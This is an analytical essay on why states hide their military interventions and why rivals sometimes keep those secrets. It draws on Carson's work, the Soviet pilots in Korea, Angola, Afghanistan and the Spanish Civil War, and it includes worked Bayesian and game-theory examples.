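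American opinion during the Korean War shows how mixed public pressure can be. In January 1951, after China had entered the war, about two-thirds of Americans told Gallup that the United States should pull its troops out. In April, about two-thirds disapproved when Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to carry the war to China. Many of them admired MacArthur personally, so the second poll does not measure support for a wider war. Together, the polls suggest that many voters disliked the limited war and might have accepted either withdrawing or fighting to win.

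If so, Truman had reason to hide the Soviet pilots from doves as well as hawks. Shulsky argues that a government may keep a rival's secret because the news would frighten its own public, or third parties, into opposing its part in the war. On this argument, the domestic-dove explanation can account for collusion, though Carson thinks it cannot. Both explanations predict silence, but officials' records could distinguish them by showing whether officials feared calls to bomb China, which would support Carson, or calls to bring the troops home, which would support the older view.

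### Looking passive at home

Even if the public is hawkish, secrecy may be a bad way for a leader to handle the pressure. Weeks observes in her review that Carson assumes publics lean towards firmness during the wars he studies. A democratic leader who intervenes covertly must then pretend to stay out of a war that voters want to enter. Opposition politicians and interest groups will accuse the leader of doing nothing, and the leader cannot answer them without revealing the intervention.

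The objection applies mainly to the intervener, because secrecy may protect it from the rival's hawks but create problems with its own. A detector that keeps a rival's secret has less to explain, since voters who have not heard of a provocation do not expect a response.

Carson suggests ways around the problem besides pairing covert with open intervention, as Johnson did. One is partial exposure. Press coverage of American aid to the Afghan resistance, for example, reassured hawks that Reagan was doing something. Presidents can also brief congressional oversight committees privately. Carson gives the example of a covert cyberattack in retaliation for an earlier provocation, which a president could reveal to hawkish legislators without announcing it to the public.

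These remedies are risky because anything that reassures hawks at home may also reach hawks abroad. Carson admits that press coverage makes secrecy less effective at controlling escalation. The risk was relatively low in the Afghan case because the Soviet government controlled its press and could keep American newspaper stories from most of its citizens. If both countries had a free press, a leak that pleased one public could anger the other.

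Weeks also notes that few of the covert interventions in Carson's book were by democracies. American covert action in Korea and Laos accompanied larger open wars, in which presidents could show that they were acting. The only major stand-alone case is American aid to Afghanistan from 1980, when the public was still weary of war and unlikely to push its leaders into a conflict. That case therefore gives little support to the idea that democratic leaders act secretly to avoid pressure from hawks at home, though American leaders may still have feared provoking Moscow.

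### Evading democratic checks

Weeks's other objection is that, after a leak, voters who would have supported an intervention may still resent the leader for hiding it from them and from the institutions meant to oversee it. Rivals usually detect covert interventions, according to Carson, and insiders can also leak them, so a democratic leader has to take this risk seriously. Weeks thinks the leader must weigh the political damage from escalation against the damage from seeming weak or undemocratic, and that it is not obvious which is worse.

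Autocrats face both problems less sharply. They depend less on public support, and the members of the elite who can threaten them will often know what their forces are doing even when the public does not. But by the logic of Carson's theory, they also have less need for secrecy at home, because an autocrat who can safely ignore public opinion can show restraint even after an open provocation. Such a leader's main domestic worry would be hawks within the elite, and secrecy offers little protection from them. Hawks in rival countries would still be a reason to act covertly, as they were for Germany in Spain.

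Regime type is also a crude measure of the risk. Winter-Levy points out that even the United States and Britain differ in their press laws and in how much journalists defer to the government, which makes secrets easier to keep in some democracies than in others.

### What Americans think of secrecy

Opinion polls seem to support Weeks's fear of a backlash. In a 2012 poll about how to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, fewer Americans chose covert action than open military action. But people may dislike covert action because they expect it to fail or to involve ugly methods, rather than because it is secret. In *Why So Secretive?* (2020), Rachel Myrick designed three survey experiments to separate these reasons.

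Each experiment had about 1,000 American respondents, whom Myrick recruited online in November 2018. Everyone read stories about two invented foreign crises, one involving a repressive dictator and the other a civil war that threatened to spread. In one story the American government told the public about its intervention, and in the other it kept the intervention completely secret. Respondents rated the government's actions from 1 (strong disapproval) to 7 (strong approval), then learned whether the intervention had succeeded and gave a second rating. Myrick told them in every case that no Americans had died but that many civilians had.

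The first experiment also varied whether the government sent money and weapons or a small military force. In the second, some respondents read that more than 80% of the public opposed interfering. In the third, respondents who read about a secret operation also read that military experts said secrecy would not affect the outcome, which removed the usual excuse for secrecy.

| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before the outcome is known | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
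|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Money and weapons, or troops | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2. Public opposition | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3. Secrecy with no military benefit | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

The figures are points on the seven-point scale. Respondents preferred openness, especially when secrecy had no military purpose, but they cared much more about whether the operation worked. The penalty for secrecy also shrank once they knew the result. To check whether asking twice had exaggerated the importance of success, Myrick repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 people, who gave only one rating after reading the whole story. The effect of secrecy was even smaller in the repeat.

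Surprisingly, respondents did not object more to secrecy when the government used troops or when it defied overwhelming public opposition. Such opposition lowered approval of open and secret operations alike. This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that voters especially resent a leader who hides a policy to get around them.

Success affects public support for real interventions too. Myrick cites earlier research finding that 32% of the public supported the 1989 American invasion of Panama beforehand and 82.5% supported it shortly after it succeeded. A leader who expects a covert operation to work may therefore have little to fear from its exposure. Failure would be politically damaging whether the operation was covert or open.

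The experiments probably understate the danger of a scandal. Respondents read only a few neutral sentences, whereas a real scandal can bring congressional hearings, hostile newspaper coverage and accusations of lawbreaking. Reagan's approval fell from 63% to 47% in Gallup polls between October and December 1986, as the Iran-Contra affair became public. The affair also involved apparent lawbreaking and a reversal of Reagan's stated policy on Iran, so secrecy alone cannot explain the fall.

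Myrick's results therefore weaken Weeks's objection about democratic checks more than her objection about weakness. All the respondents knew that their government had acted, so the results don't show how voters react when an intervention stays secret and the president appears to be doing nothing about a foreign war that is going badly.

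## What a secret intervention tells the rival

Carson's other mechanism works between governments. A government that discovers a rival's forces in a local war has to guess how far the rival intends to go, and if it overestimates this, it may widen the war itself. Carson thinks concealment can correct the guess, because an intervener that hides its forces from the public shows restraint as well as resolve. He told E-International Relations that hiding a breach of a war's limits signals to the adversary that both sides "hope to keep a lid on the conflict".

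The Soviet air campaign in Korea gave the Americans evidence of both resolve and restraint. *Covert Wars, To What End?*, Christopher Preble's review of Carson's book in War on the Rocks, recounts that Stalin's pilots had orders to speak only memorized Chinese words over the radio during dogfights. According to one veteran, they did so until the first real fight, when they forgot their Chinese and swore in Russian. Moscow also kept them away from the sea and from UN-held territory, where the Americans might have captured one. Anyone listening in could learn that Russians were flying the aircraft and that their commanders had gone to great lengths to disguise it. These rules made the pilots worse at fighting, which is a reason to think Moscow was serious about them.

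### What the rival has to detect

A rival must detect a secret intervention to learn anything from it, but it can do so without capturing a pilot. Joseph and Malis point out that observers also infer secret action from results, because a government looks suspicious when it gets what it wanted without any visible means. American pilots in Korea noticed that some of the enemy's MiG pilots were far better than others and nicknamed them "honchos". A government can weaken such inferences with a cover story, which Joseph and Malis define as an open action that offers another explanation for the outcome. China's declared "volunteers" could have served as one for the MiGs' success. But a cover story that convinces the rival also hides the evidence of restraint, so an intervener that wants to reassure its rival needs one that convinces only the public.

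The rival also has to work out whom the intervener was hiding from, because concealment reassures it only if it believes the intervener meant to fool someone else. China hid its divisions from the UN command in October 1950 to surprise it, and commanders who discover an enemy army waiting to attack will not take the concealment for restraint. Moscow, by contrast, could hardly have expected its pilots to fight for two years without American intelligence noticing.

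### Covert communication

Carson and Yarhi-Milo set out to explain how governments communicate in secret, which many scholars had considered a poor way to convey intentions because the usual methods of making a threat believable depend on publicity. They ask whether the audience can understand a covert message (intelligibility) and whether it has reason to believe the message (credibility). They consider two audiences, local allies, who observe covert aid because they receive it, and strategic adversaries, who observe it through their intelligence services.

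To interpret a covert action, an observer has to compare it with what the state might have done instead. In a passage that O'Rourke quotes, Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that when a leader cannot realistically intervene openly, observers will compare covert aid with "the more plausible alternatives of inaction or diplomacy". By that standard, even a modest arms shipment looks like a sign of commitment. The observer also has to know something about the leader. In the E-International Relations interview, Carson gives the example of an increase in covert aid to Saudi operations in Yemen. He thinks it could have meant many things under Donald Trump but far fewer under George W. Bush or Barack Obama.

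Any state can claim to be committed, so observers look for behaviour that an uncommitted state would avoid. Carson and Yarhi-Milo identify three sources of credibility:

- **Sunk costs.** The state spends money, weapons and sometimes lives that it cannot get back.
- **Counter-escalation risk.** The rival may retaliate or increase its own aid, a danger that a state with little interest in the war would not accept.
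- **Domestic political risk.** A leader who acts despite opposition at home risks a scandal, and so appears more determined than the opposition.

All of these concern resolve, which Carson and Yarhi-Milo define as "determination to stand firm to protect one's interest". Carson's theory of limited war also needs evidence of restraint, which comes from what the intervener gives up to stay hidden, such as larger forces and better weapons. The two claims are in tension because covert aid demonstrates resolve by being dangerous and restraint by being fairly safe. They are consistent only if observers judge resolve by comparing covert aid with doing nothing, and restraint by comparing it with sending an army openly.

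Secrecy is not reassuring in itself. The historian Adrian Hänni, writing for Centrum Balticum, extends Carson and Yarhi-Milo's framework to messages that intelligence services send to their own members, to rivals or allies, and to the wider public. Most of his examples are threats. The KGB killed defectors to frighten other Soviet officers out of defecting. Mossad agents who shot Herberts Cukurs, a Latvian Nazi collaborator, in Uruguay in 1965 left a letter of confession in the form of a verdict, which Hänni takes as a warning to other Nazi fugitives. Carson's reply to his reviewers in Goddard's roundtable offers a more reassuring example, suggesting that when Iran and the United States provoked each other in 2019 and 2020, observers could read covert responses as a sign of wanting to calm things down and open ones as an invitation to a larger conflict.

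### Angola and Afghanistan

Carson and Yarhi-Milo use declassified records to test their argument on Soviet and American covert interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. They find that adversaries and local partners noticed the covert aid and drew conclusions about resolve from it.

Angola was due to become independent from Portugal in November 1975, and three armed movements were fighting to rule it. The Soviet Union was arming one of them, the MPLA. In July President Gerald Ford approved a CIA programme to arm the other two, the FNLA and UNITA, partly through neighbouring Zaire. South Africa secretly sent troops to help them in October. Cuba already had instructors with the MPLA and began sending combat troops in November. By the following spring it had more than 30,000 soldiers in Angola, and the MPLA had taken power.

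Concern about how inaction would look strongly influenced Ford's decision. Saigon had fallen in April, and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, feared that Moscow and friendly African governments would decide that the United States no longer resisted Soviet advances. Nathaniel Davis, the State Department's senior official for Africa, warned that the operation would not stay secret, and that Washington would stake its prestige on a contest in which Moscow could easily send more. He resigned after Ford went ahead. In December newspapers exposed the programme and the Senate voted to cut off its funds. By Christmas, Soviet and Cuban leaders had reason to revise whatever they had concluded about American resolve in the summer.

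Americans detected the Cuban intervention in Angola and understood that someone was determined to win, but they may have attributed that determination to the wrong government. Ronald Reagan and many others believed that Moscow had pushed its Cuban proxies into Angola, and that Ford and Kissinger had "made demands unbacked by action". In Jacobin's *Henry in Angola* (2024), the historian Piero Gleijeses agrees only that Ford and Kissinger fumbled their response. His earlier research in Cuban archives led him to conclude that Fidel Castro had sent the troops on his own initiative.

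Small Wars Journal (2025) goes further, arguing that neither superpower thought Angola especially important. On its account, unintended signals, misunderstandings and miscommunication drew them in and helped turn scattered local violence into large-scale conventional war. This seriously challenges the idea that covert signals keep wars small. A government that overestimates its rival's commitment has a reason to send more aid, and the rival may then make the same mistake. Carson and Yarhi-Milo may be right that both sides inferred resolve from covert aid, but that inference could still have made the war bigger.

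Afghanistan fits Carson's theory better. After Soviet troops invaded in December 1979, the CIA sent the Afghan resistance weapons through Pakistan. Many were Soviet designs from countries such as Egypt and China, so they did not point to an American supplier. According to War on the Rocks, American officials kept even this small programme quiet because they feared that disclosure would provoke a Soviet attack on Pakistan. Pakistan's president, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, had the most to lose, and he reportedly wanted to keep pressure on the Soviets without letting the conflict escalate out of control. In March 1985 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-166, that authorized more sophisticated weapons and changed the aim from harassing Soviet forces to making them leave. In 1986 the United States began supplying Stinger missiles, which Soviet officers could easily recognize as American.

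Moscow knew early on about American aid to the Afghan rebels and complained of it in public. Soviet and Afghan government aircraft bombed Pakistani border areas, but the Soviet army never invaded Pakistan. Soviet leaders may have held back because American secrecy persuaded them that Washington wanted a limited war, but they also had an army tied down in Afghanistan and little wish to attack an American ally. Steadily increasing aid is decent evidence of resolve, and Carson and Yarhi-Milo mainly report that inference. To show that the secrecy itself reassured Moscow, a historian would need Soviet records in which officials took it as a sign that Washington wanted to keep the war limited.

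### How much a rival should learn from secrecy

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, makes the reasoning about restraint more exact. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an intervener has either limited or expansionist aims, and its rival initially thinks the two are equally likely. Interveners with limited aims act covertly 80% of the time and openly otherwise. Expansionists do so covertly only 30% of the time, because they want the military advantages of acting openly.

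Out of 200 interveners, 100 have limited aims and 80 of those act covertly. Thirty of the 100 expansionists do so too. A rival that detects a covert intervention is therefore facing one of 110 interveners, of whom 80 have limited aims:

P(limited | covert) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

Detecting the covert intervention raises the rival's belief that the intervener has limited aims from 50% to about 73%, whereas an open intervention would have lowered it to 22%. A rival that started at only 10% would end at about 23%, so secrecy does the least to calm the most suspicious governments.

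Expansionists can also exploit the pattern. If they too act covertly 80% of the time, there are 160 covert interveners, and 80 of them have limited aims. The rival then learns nothing from the secrecy and still puts the chance that it faces an intervener with limited aims at 50%.

Whether expansionists will go that far depends on how much military effectiveness they lose by hiding. Suppose each percentage point of the rival's trust is worth 0.1 units to an expansionist. At the original rates, covert action leaves the rival's trust about 51 points higher than open action does, a gain of about 5 units. If hiding reduces military effectiveness by the equivalent of 3.3 units, more expansionists will start to hide, and covert action will become less reassuring. Once half of them hide, the rival's trust is 62% after a covert intervention and 29% after an open one. That 33-point gap is worth 3.3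 units, which only offsets the lost effectiveness, so no more expansionists start to hide. In this example, the rival learns nothing from whether an intervention is covert only if expansionists can hide without losing any effectiveness.

Germany tried to hide its intervention in the Spanish Civil War, and it started a general European war five months after the Spanish war ended. Anyone who took the secrecy as a sign that Hitler wanted to keep the fighting in Spain limited was probably right, but it would have been a bad mistake to conclude that his aims were limited in general. Carson's argument depends only on the narrower inference, but a worried government also has to consider whether the intervening state will start another war.

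### O'Rourke's objections

O'Rourke finds Carson and Yarhi-Milo's article persuasive overall but thinks an observer could read each of their three sources of credibility the other way. Covert aid costs less than open intervention, and the government need not account publicly for the money, so it would suit a leader who fears being tied to a commitment. Carson's own work holds that states act covertly to reduce the risk of escalation, which makes covertness odd evidence that a state is willing to run that risk. And a leader who hides an operation because it is unpopular may abandon it once it is exposed. The United States did withdraw from Angola after its operation was exposed, although Congress forced the withdrawal on a president who wanted to continue.

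Carson and Yarhi-Milo reply that observers ignore the option of open intervention when the leader could not realistically choose it. O'Rourke asks how constrained a leader has to be before this is true. In American operations against the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies, Washington ruled out open intervention for fear of a third world war, and observers could easily see why. But those operations were a minority of the 66 covert attempts at regime change that she compares with 6 overt ones. In most of the others, she argues, the stakes were too low to justify an invasion. American officials understood that invading Guatemala in 1954, or Chile between 1964 and 1973, would be more likely to succeed than a covert operation. They chose covert action because it required less military force and fewer resources, and would do less damage to the country's reputation.

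The distribution of her cases supports this. Her later book counts 64 covert attempts, and War on the Rocks reports that 18 of them were in the Western Hemisphere, along with 3 overt ones. If the total of 6 overt attempts still holds, 86% of American attempts in the hemisphere were covert, compared with 94% elsewhere. Washington thus chose secrecy at almost as high a rate in its own neighbourhood, where a clash with Soviet forces was usually least likely. A rival that knows this should learn little from American secrecy in any particular case. The count shows how often a state can have other reasons for secrecy, though it does not directly test Carson's argument, because he leaves covert regime change out of his definition of intervention.

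Dan Reiter's review in Goddard's roundtable offers similar explanations for interventions in the wars that Carson does study. Reiter suggests that Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union could accept limited interventions in Spain because they did not care intensely about who won, and that the Soviet Union could keep its role in Vietnam small and covert because North Vietnam was holding its own. A rival might therefore see restraint when the intervening state simply had little at stake, or had an ally that did not yet need more help.

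O'Rourke also finds the case studies circular at times, because the main message of a covert intervention seems to be that the state was willing to intervene covertly. A rival that has detected the intervention already knows this. It would rather know whether the state will openly send troops if its ally starts to lose, and O'Rourke asks how covert aid could convey that.

Adding a third kind of state to the Bayesian example answers part of this. Suppose the rival thinks the other state is equally likely to have little interest in the war, limited aims or expansionist aims. States with limited or expansionist aims behave as before. States with little interest in the war stay out 90% of the time and intervene covertly 10% of the time.

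| What the rival observes | Little interest | Limited aims | Expansionist aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Covert intervention | 8% | 67% | 25% |
| Covert intervention, if states with little interest use it 70% of the time | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| Open intervention | 0% | 22% | 78% |

Covert action here is evidence of resolve, because it makes the intervener much less likely to have little interest, and evidence of restraint, because it makes expansionist aims less likely. The third row represents O'Rourke's low-stakes cases, in which secret aid is so easy to provide that even states with little interest often send it. The evidence of resolve then largely disappears, but the chance that the rival is facing an expansionist still falls from 25% to 17%. Her argument therefore weakens Carson and Yarhi-Milo's claim about resolve more than Carson's claim about limited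 war. It also weakens the second claim, because a rival that sees weakness may press its advantage and enlarge the war.

O'Rourke's doubt about how a rival would recognise a covert operation as a signal also has a fairly good answer. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which a government issues to convey something, from indices, which observers trust because they think the government could not easily fake them. American officials who learned about the Chinese radio commands could treat them as an index of Moscow's caution whether or not Stalin meant to tell them anything. The charge of circularity is harder to answer. A rival that sees a state lose pilots in secret for two years can learn that the state will probably keep sending them for a third. But it is difficult to see how covert losses could show what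 the state would do if its ally collapsed.

### The cost of concealment

If secrecy is informative only when it burdens the state that keeps it, the source of that burden matters. In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) examine a related problem, in which a state behaves in a friendly way and its rival wonders whether it is secretly planning something hostile. Earlier work treated friendly behaviour as uninformative because it assumed that a hostile state could keep it up without any disadvantage. Yoder and Spaniel argue that there is a disadvantage, because officials have to communicate to plan and carry out a policy, and outsiders may learn what they say. To prevent this, a government has to monitor its own people and restrict who talks to whom, which makes the policy worse.

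In Yoder and Spaniel's *Supplementary Appendix for "Costly Concealment"* (2022), the state chooses whether to pursue a hostile policy and how much secrecy, *s*, to use. In a simple version, secrecy reduces the policy's value to the state to 1 − *s*. The rival fails to notice the policy with probability *s*(1 − *t*), where *t* measures how transparent the state's policymaking is. If the rival contains any policy it notices, and the state gains nothing from a contained policy, the state's expected gain is *s*(1 − *s*)(1 − *t*). This is greatest at *s* = 1/2, where the policy has lost half its value and the expected gain is (1 − *t*)/4.

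Suppose also that the state loses 0.2 under the status quo, and that states differ in how much they lose by pursuing a hostile policy, with every loss from 0 to 1 equally likely. A state pursues the policy if this loss is below 0.2 + (1 − *t*)/4. If the rival loses 0.3 by containing the policy, the results are as follows.

| Transparency (*t*) | States that pursue the hostile policy | Chance that the rival misses it | Chance of hidden hostility when the rival sees only friendliness |
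|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 50% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 32.5% | 25% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 10% | 3% |

Transparency makes friendly behaviour more reassuring because fewer states attempt a secret policy and fewer attempts escape notice. Yoder and Spaniel prove that both effects hold generally when the rival contains a state it sees acting with hostility and otherwise trusts a state that looks friendly. They also find that a determinedly hostile state can gain from a little more transparency. A very suspicious rival would contain the state however it behaved, but some transparency can make that rival trusting enough to exploit. Beyond that point, more transparency hurts the state.

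Yoder and Spaniel illustrate the argument with German attempts at reassurance in July 1914. Germany had privately promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, but the Kaiser left for his annual cruise off Norway and the chief of the general staff stayed at a spa. Appearing calm in this way has a drawback, since it takes decision-makers away from the capital during a crisis. In this case it was also misleading. A rival that reasons correctly from friendly behaviour will still sometimes be wrong (see the last column of the table).

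The model supports the idea that hiding hampers the state that hides, but the rival in the model is reassured by finding no sign of hostility. In Carson's theory, the rival finds the hostile act and is reassured by the attempt to hide it. In the case just worked through, every state that acts secretly chooses the same level of secrecy, however strong its motive. The rival therefore learns nothing about the state's aims from how hard it tried to hide, and contains any policy it discovers.

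The result changes when containment would do the rival a lot of harm, for example by risking a larger war. If containing the policy would do the rival 0.75 in harm, the state chooses a secrecy level of only 0.25, which reduces the policy's own harm to the rival from 1 to the same 0.75. With *t* at zero, the rival lets a policy it has discovered go ahead one time in three. This suggests another reason why the United States might have tolerated the Soviet pilots in Korea. Pilots who had to stay away from the front and fight in a language they barely knew did less damage than they could have, and bombing their bases in China might have harmed the United States more than tolerating them. American officials could have concluded this without believing anything about Stalin's intentions.

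## Why a rival keeps the secret

By the spring of 1951 American officials knew that Soviet pilots were fighting in Korea, and they could have announced it at any time in the next two years. Carson thinks they stayed quiet to keep the war limited. This explanation can be checked against what they knew and wrote at the time.

### The air war over Korea

On 12 October 1950 the CIA advised that Soviet leaders would not risk a general war by intervening directly in Korea. Less than three weeks later, Soviet pilots in MiG-15 jets fought American aircraft near the Chinese border. *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement* (Lineer 1993), written by an American army officer, uses declassified American files and the first Soviet memoirs to reconstruct the campaign that followed.

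The pilots belonged to the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps. They flew from Chinese airfields just north of the Yalu River and protected the routes that supplied the Chinese and North Korean armies. By 1952 the corps had three fighter divisions and two anti-aircraft divisions, and Soviet gunners were serving inside North Korea. Lineer argues that neither China nor North Korea could have mounted an effective air defence without the corps.

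Soviet pilots in the Korean War wore Chinese uniforms and flew aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. On the ground, some of them posed as commercial travellers. Their commanders forbade them to chase enemy aircraft south of a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan, and American pilots learned to use the line to their advantage. Georgy Lobov, a Soviet general who fought in the campaign, later wrote that Moscow replaced whole divisions at once, and that the new arrivals knew little about fighting in Korea because their predecessors' experience was secret.

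Even with these handicaps, the corps did serious damage. Its attacks on American B-29 bombers in October 1951 helped end daylight bombing raids. Soviet records credit Soviet crews with 1,097 enemy aircraft over the whole war, although the lowest estimate for the pilots alone is 142.

Estimates of how many Soviet personnel took part vary widely, mainly because some count the people present at one time and others count everyone who served.

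| What the figure counts | Soviet personnel | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| In North Korea, summer 1951 | Up to 20,000 | American estimate |
| Involved in the war, July 1952 | 25,000–30,000 | American estimate |
| Strength of the 64th Corps, 1952–1953 | 26,000 | Lobov |
| In North Korea, end of May 1953 | Up to 10,000 | American estimate |
| Everyone who served during the war | 40,000–70,000 | Schuessler's summary of Carson |

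The total is much higher than the other figures because divisions rotated in and out. The 1953 estimate of 10,000 leaves out the airfields in China, so the fall to that figure does not necessarily mean that Moscow was withdrawing. Lobov wrote that the corps stayed at full strength until the end.

### What Washington knew

American pilots had seen European faces in the cockpits of enemy jets. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that they also knew China had no trained fighter pilots. Intelligence agencies got more systematic evidence from intercepted radio traffic. In July 1952 the CIA (1952) circulated an analysis of messages sent by ground controllers between March and May. The analysts concluded that Soviet pilots had flown about three-quarters of the MiGs in combat and Chinese pilots about a tenth. They could not identify the rest.

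American officials publicly blamed China. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, said after a visit to the region that "Communist China has become one of the major air powers of the world." According to The Washington Times (2003), many pilots serving under him heard Russian voices over the radio every day. Vandenberg kept quiet about the Soviet pilots, and his statement also supported Moscow's cover story.

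American analysts also noticed that Moscow was holding back. The State Department's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, an intelligence estimate from July 1952, judged that the Kremlin "has sought to limit its own role in the Korean war". The analysts thought Soviet leaders would see a grave risk of global war in sending their pilots over UN-held territory. A month earlier, analysts had thought Moscow was unlikely to send ground units to the front, because that would increase the risk of Soviet involvement being proved.

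These judgements support Carson's claim that a rival can recognise restraint in a covert intervention. But the analysts seem to have inferred restraint at least as much from where the pilots flew as from their disguises. If the Soviets had flown openly but stayed north of the same line, they might have conveyed much the same message, though the American public would have been much angrier.

### Why the Americans said nothing

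Paul Nitze, who headed the State Department's policy planning staff in the early 1950s, gave the clearest explanation of the silence. In an article on the Korean War Educator website, he says that if officials had disclosed the facts, "the American public would demand retaliation", and that they did not want a war with the Soviet Union. Carson's theory requires this fear of calls to retaliate, rather than calls to bring the troops home. However, Nitze was speaking long after the event, and the story of a government prudently avoiding a world war reflected well on him.

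Documents from the time show the policy more clearly than the reasons for it. Lineer found that the Truman administration accused Moscow of almost everything except fighting. In January 1953 the Psychological Strategy Board, which coordinated American propaganda, proposed Russian-language broadcasts and leaflets to encourage defections. Officials rejected the proposal because people might infer that Americans were fighting Russians. That spring, returning prisoners of war described Soviet pilots taking off from an airfield near their camp. Officials classified the accounts, and policy allowed "no unfavorable publicity concerning Soviet participation".

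Lineer also sets out three options that Truman's advisers might have considered: revealing the Soviet role, doing nothing, or actively concealing it. He argues that concealment best suited a president who wanted a limited war, since an outraged public might have forced him to ask for a declaration of war. The reconstruction is plausible, but Lineer cites no meeting at which anyone compared the options.

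The need to protect intelligence sources probably explains part of the silence. On 18 November 1952, fighters from the aircraft carrier USS *Oriskany* fought MiGs that had come from a base near Vladivostok, in the Soviet Union. The Navy kept the fight secret. Royce Williams, one of the American pilots, recalled decades later that an admiral had told him to keep quiet, and later accounts link the order to secret radio interception. But the need to protect intercepts does not explain why officials refused to drop leaflets in Russian or publish prisoners' eyewitness accounts, since neither would have revealed an intercepted message.

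In a review of Carson's book, Abram Shulsky points out that a government may hide an intervention because it would contradict its propaganda. The Soviet Union presented itself as a peaceful outsider to the Korean War, which would have been hard to do if it had admitted that its air force was fighting there.

American officials also stayed silent after the fighting ended. In November 1953, four months after the armistice, as officials prepared for a UN debate on the treatment of prisoners, one noted that they were holding back evidence about Soviet troops "for rebuttal purposes". The American delegate then accused Soviet officers of running the prison camps but did not say that Soviet forces had fought. Carson's theory explains this later silence less well, because there was no longer a war to keep limited. Officials may have feared that the war would start again, or they may not have wanted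 to explain why they had misled the public. *The Russians in MiG Alley* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991) reported that Soviet veterans began to publicly describe their part in the war only in 1989.

### When silence pays

A rival that detects a covert intervention can have good reason to keep quiet even if it thinks a large war is unlikely. Suppose exposure would bring it a diplomatic gain worth 2 units but add 3 percentage points to the chance of a large war, in which it would lose 100 units. The expected loss from the added risk is 3 units, which is more than the gain. The rival should expose the intervention only if it thinks the added risk is below 2 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a risk to within a percentage point, so two sensible governments with the same evidence could make opposite choices.

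A third party, such as a newspaper or an ally, may reveal the intervention anyway. Suppose this adds the same 3 points to the risk of war. The detector gets no diplomatic gain and loses a further unit because its own public learns that it kept the secret. It is 4 units worse off than if nobody had revealed the intervention.

| Chance that a third party exposes the intervention | Expected result of silence | Result of exposing it first |
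|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −1 |
| 10% | −0.4 | −1 |
| 25% | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | −2 | −1 |

A rival does better to expose a covert intervention than to keep it secret once the chance that a third party will expose it rises above 25%. This can happen even if everyone who knows the secret is fairly discreet. If each outsider has an independent 5% chance of talking, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five outsiders and 26% with six, so a sixth outsider is enough to make exposure the rival's better choice.

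Governments therefore have to guess what other governments will do. Carson argues that a detector is more likely to collude when nobody else is exposing the intervention. Jessica Weeks, in the roundtable that Goddard introduced, objects that this doesn't explain why the other governments stay silent. She has a point, as an example with the same numbers illustrates. Suppose two detectors share the diplomatic gain if both expose the intervention, so each ends up with 1 − 3 = −2.

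| | The other detector stays silent | The other detector exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | −4 |
| Expose | −1 | −2 |

When two states detect a covert intervention, each does better by doing what the other does. They may both stay silent or both expose it, and either outcome can last because neither state gains by changing course alone. The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do, as with Schelling's parachutists, who must meet without being able to communicate. Carson's theory better explains why silence lasts than how it begins.

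Conditions in Korea made secrecy easier. The Soviet and Chinese governments controlled their own newspapers, and the UN command had no captured Soviet pilot to show the press. Today a third party is much more likely to expose an intervention. Winter-Levy mentions commercial satellite images and Bellingcat, a group of private researchers who identified the Russian agents suspected of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. British officials reportedly learned of several of its findings shortly before the public did.

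The example assumes that a newspaper story is as dangerous as an official announcement. If an unconfirmed story added only 1 point to the risk of war, the detector would lose 2 units rather than 4 when a third party leaked the secret, and silence would be the better choice until the chance of a leak reached 50%. The case for collusion when leaks are common therefore depends heavily on whether official confirmation makes people angrier than a press report does.

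### Carson's sixteen interventions

Carson's main case studies are the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. He adds a shorter discussion of Iran's covert role in Iraq during the American occupation. Each of the four wars included several interventions, which gave him more decisions to compare. According to John Schuessler's review in the roundtable Goddard introduced, states behaved as the theory predicts in 12 of 16 interventions, and the evidence shows they did so for the reasons it gives.

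The strength of this evidence depends on how often the theory would fit a case by luck. If each case had an even chance of fitting, 12 or more of the 16 would fit only about 4% of the time. If each had a 70% chance, perhaps because powers in such wars usually hide their role for whatever reason, that many would fit about 45% of the time. Interventions in the same war are also not independent, because the states were reacting to each other. The 12 successes are better treated as a summary of 16 historical arguments than as a statistical test.

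The Spanish Civil War contains examples of collusion. The German records that Winter-Levy describes also show Berlin tracking the Soviet Union's covert involvement, and Carson counts Nazi Germany among the governments that colluded after detecting a rival's covert involvement. Britain's behaviour in 1937 also fits the theory well. That August, Italian submarines stepped up attacks on merchant ships sailing to ports held by the Spanish Republic. British codebreakers were reading Italian naval messages, so the government knew the submarines were Italian. The following month, Britain, France and seven other states met at Nyon in Switzerland and agreed to sink submarines that attacked merchant ships, in an agreement that condemned piracy but did not name Italy.

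The attacks soon died down, and Italy even joined the patrols. Britain had threatened to sink Italian submarines without giving Mussolini a public insult to avenge. It kept the secret partly because it feared escalation and partly because the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, hoped to win Mussolini's friendship.

Other events in the same war don't fit well with the idea that rivals keep each other's secrets. The Soviet Union publicly blamed Italy for the sinkings just before the Nyon conference. It had also accused Germany and Italy of aiding Franco in October 1936, while secretly sending its own tanks and crews to Spain. Italy also publicized its own role. After Italian troops helped capture Santander in August 1937, Italian newspapers printed Mussolini's congratulations and praised the Italian commanders.

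Moscow and Rome both had something to gain from publicity. Moscow wanted Britain and France to stand up to Germany and Italy, and public anger in London and Paris would have helped. Mussolini wanted military glory. A state that detects a rival's intervention has less reason to help keep it secret if it hopes exposure will bring other powers over to its side. These disclosures did not start a wider war in 1936 or 1937, which suggests that governments can overestimate how dangerous exposure is.

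### What the archives leave out

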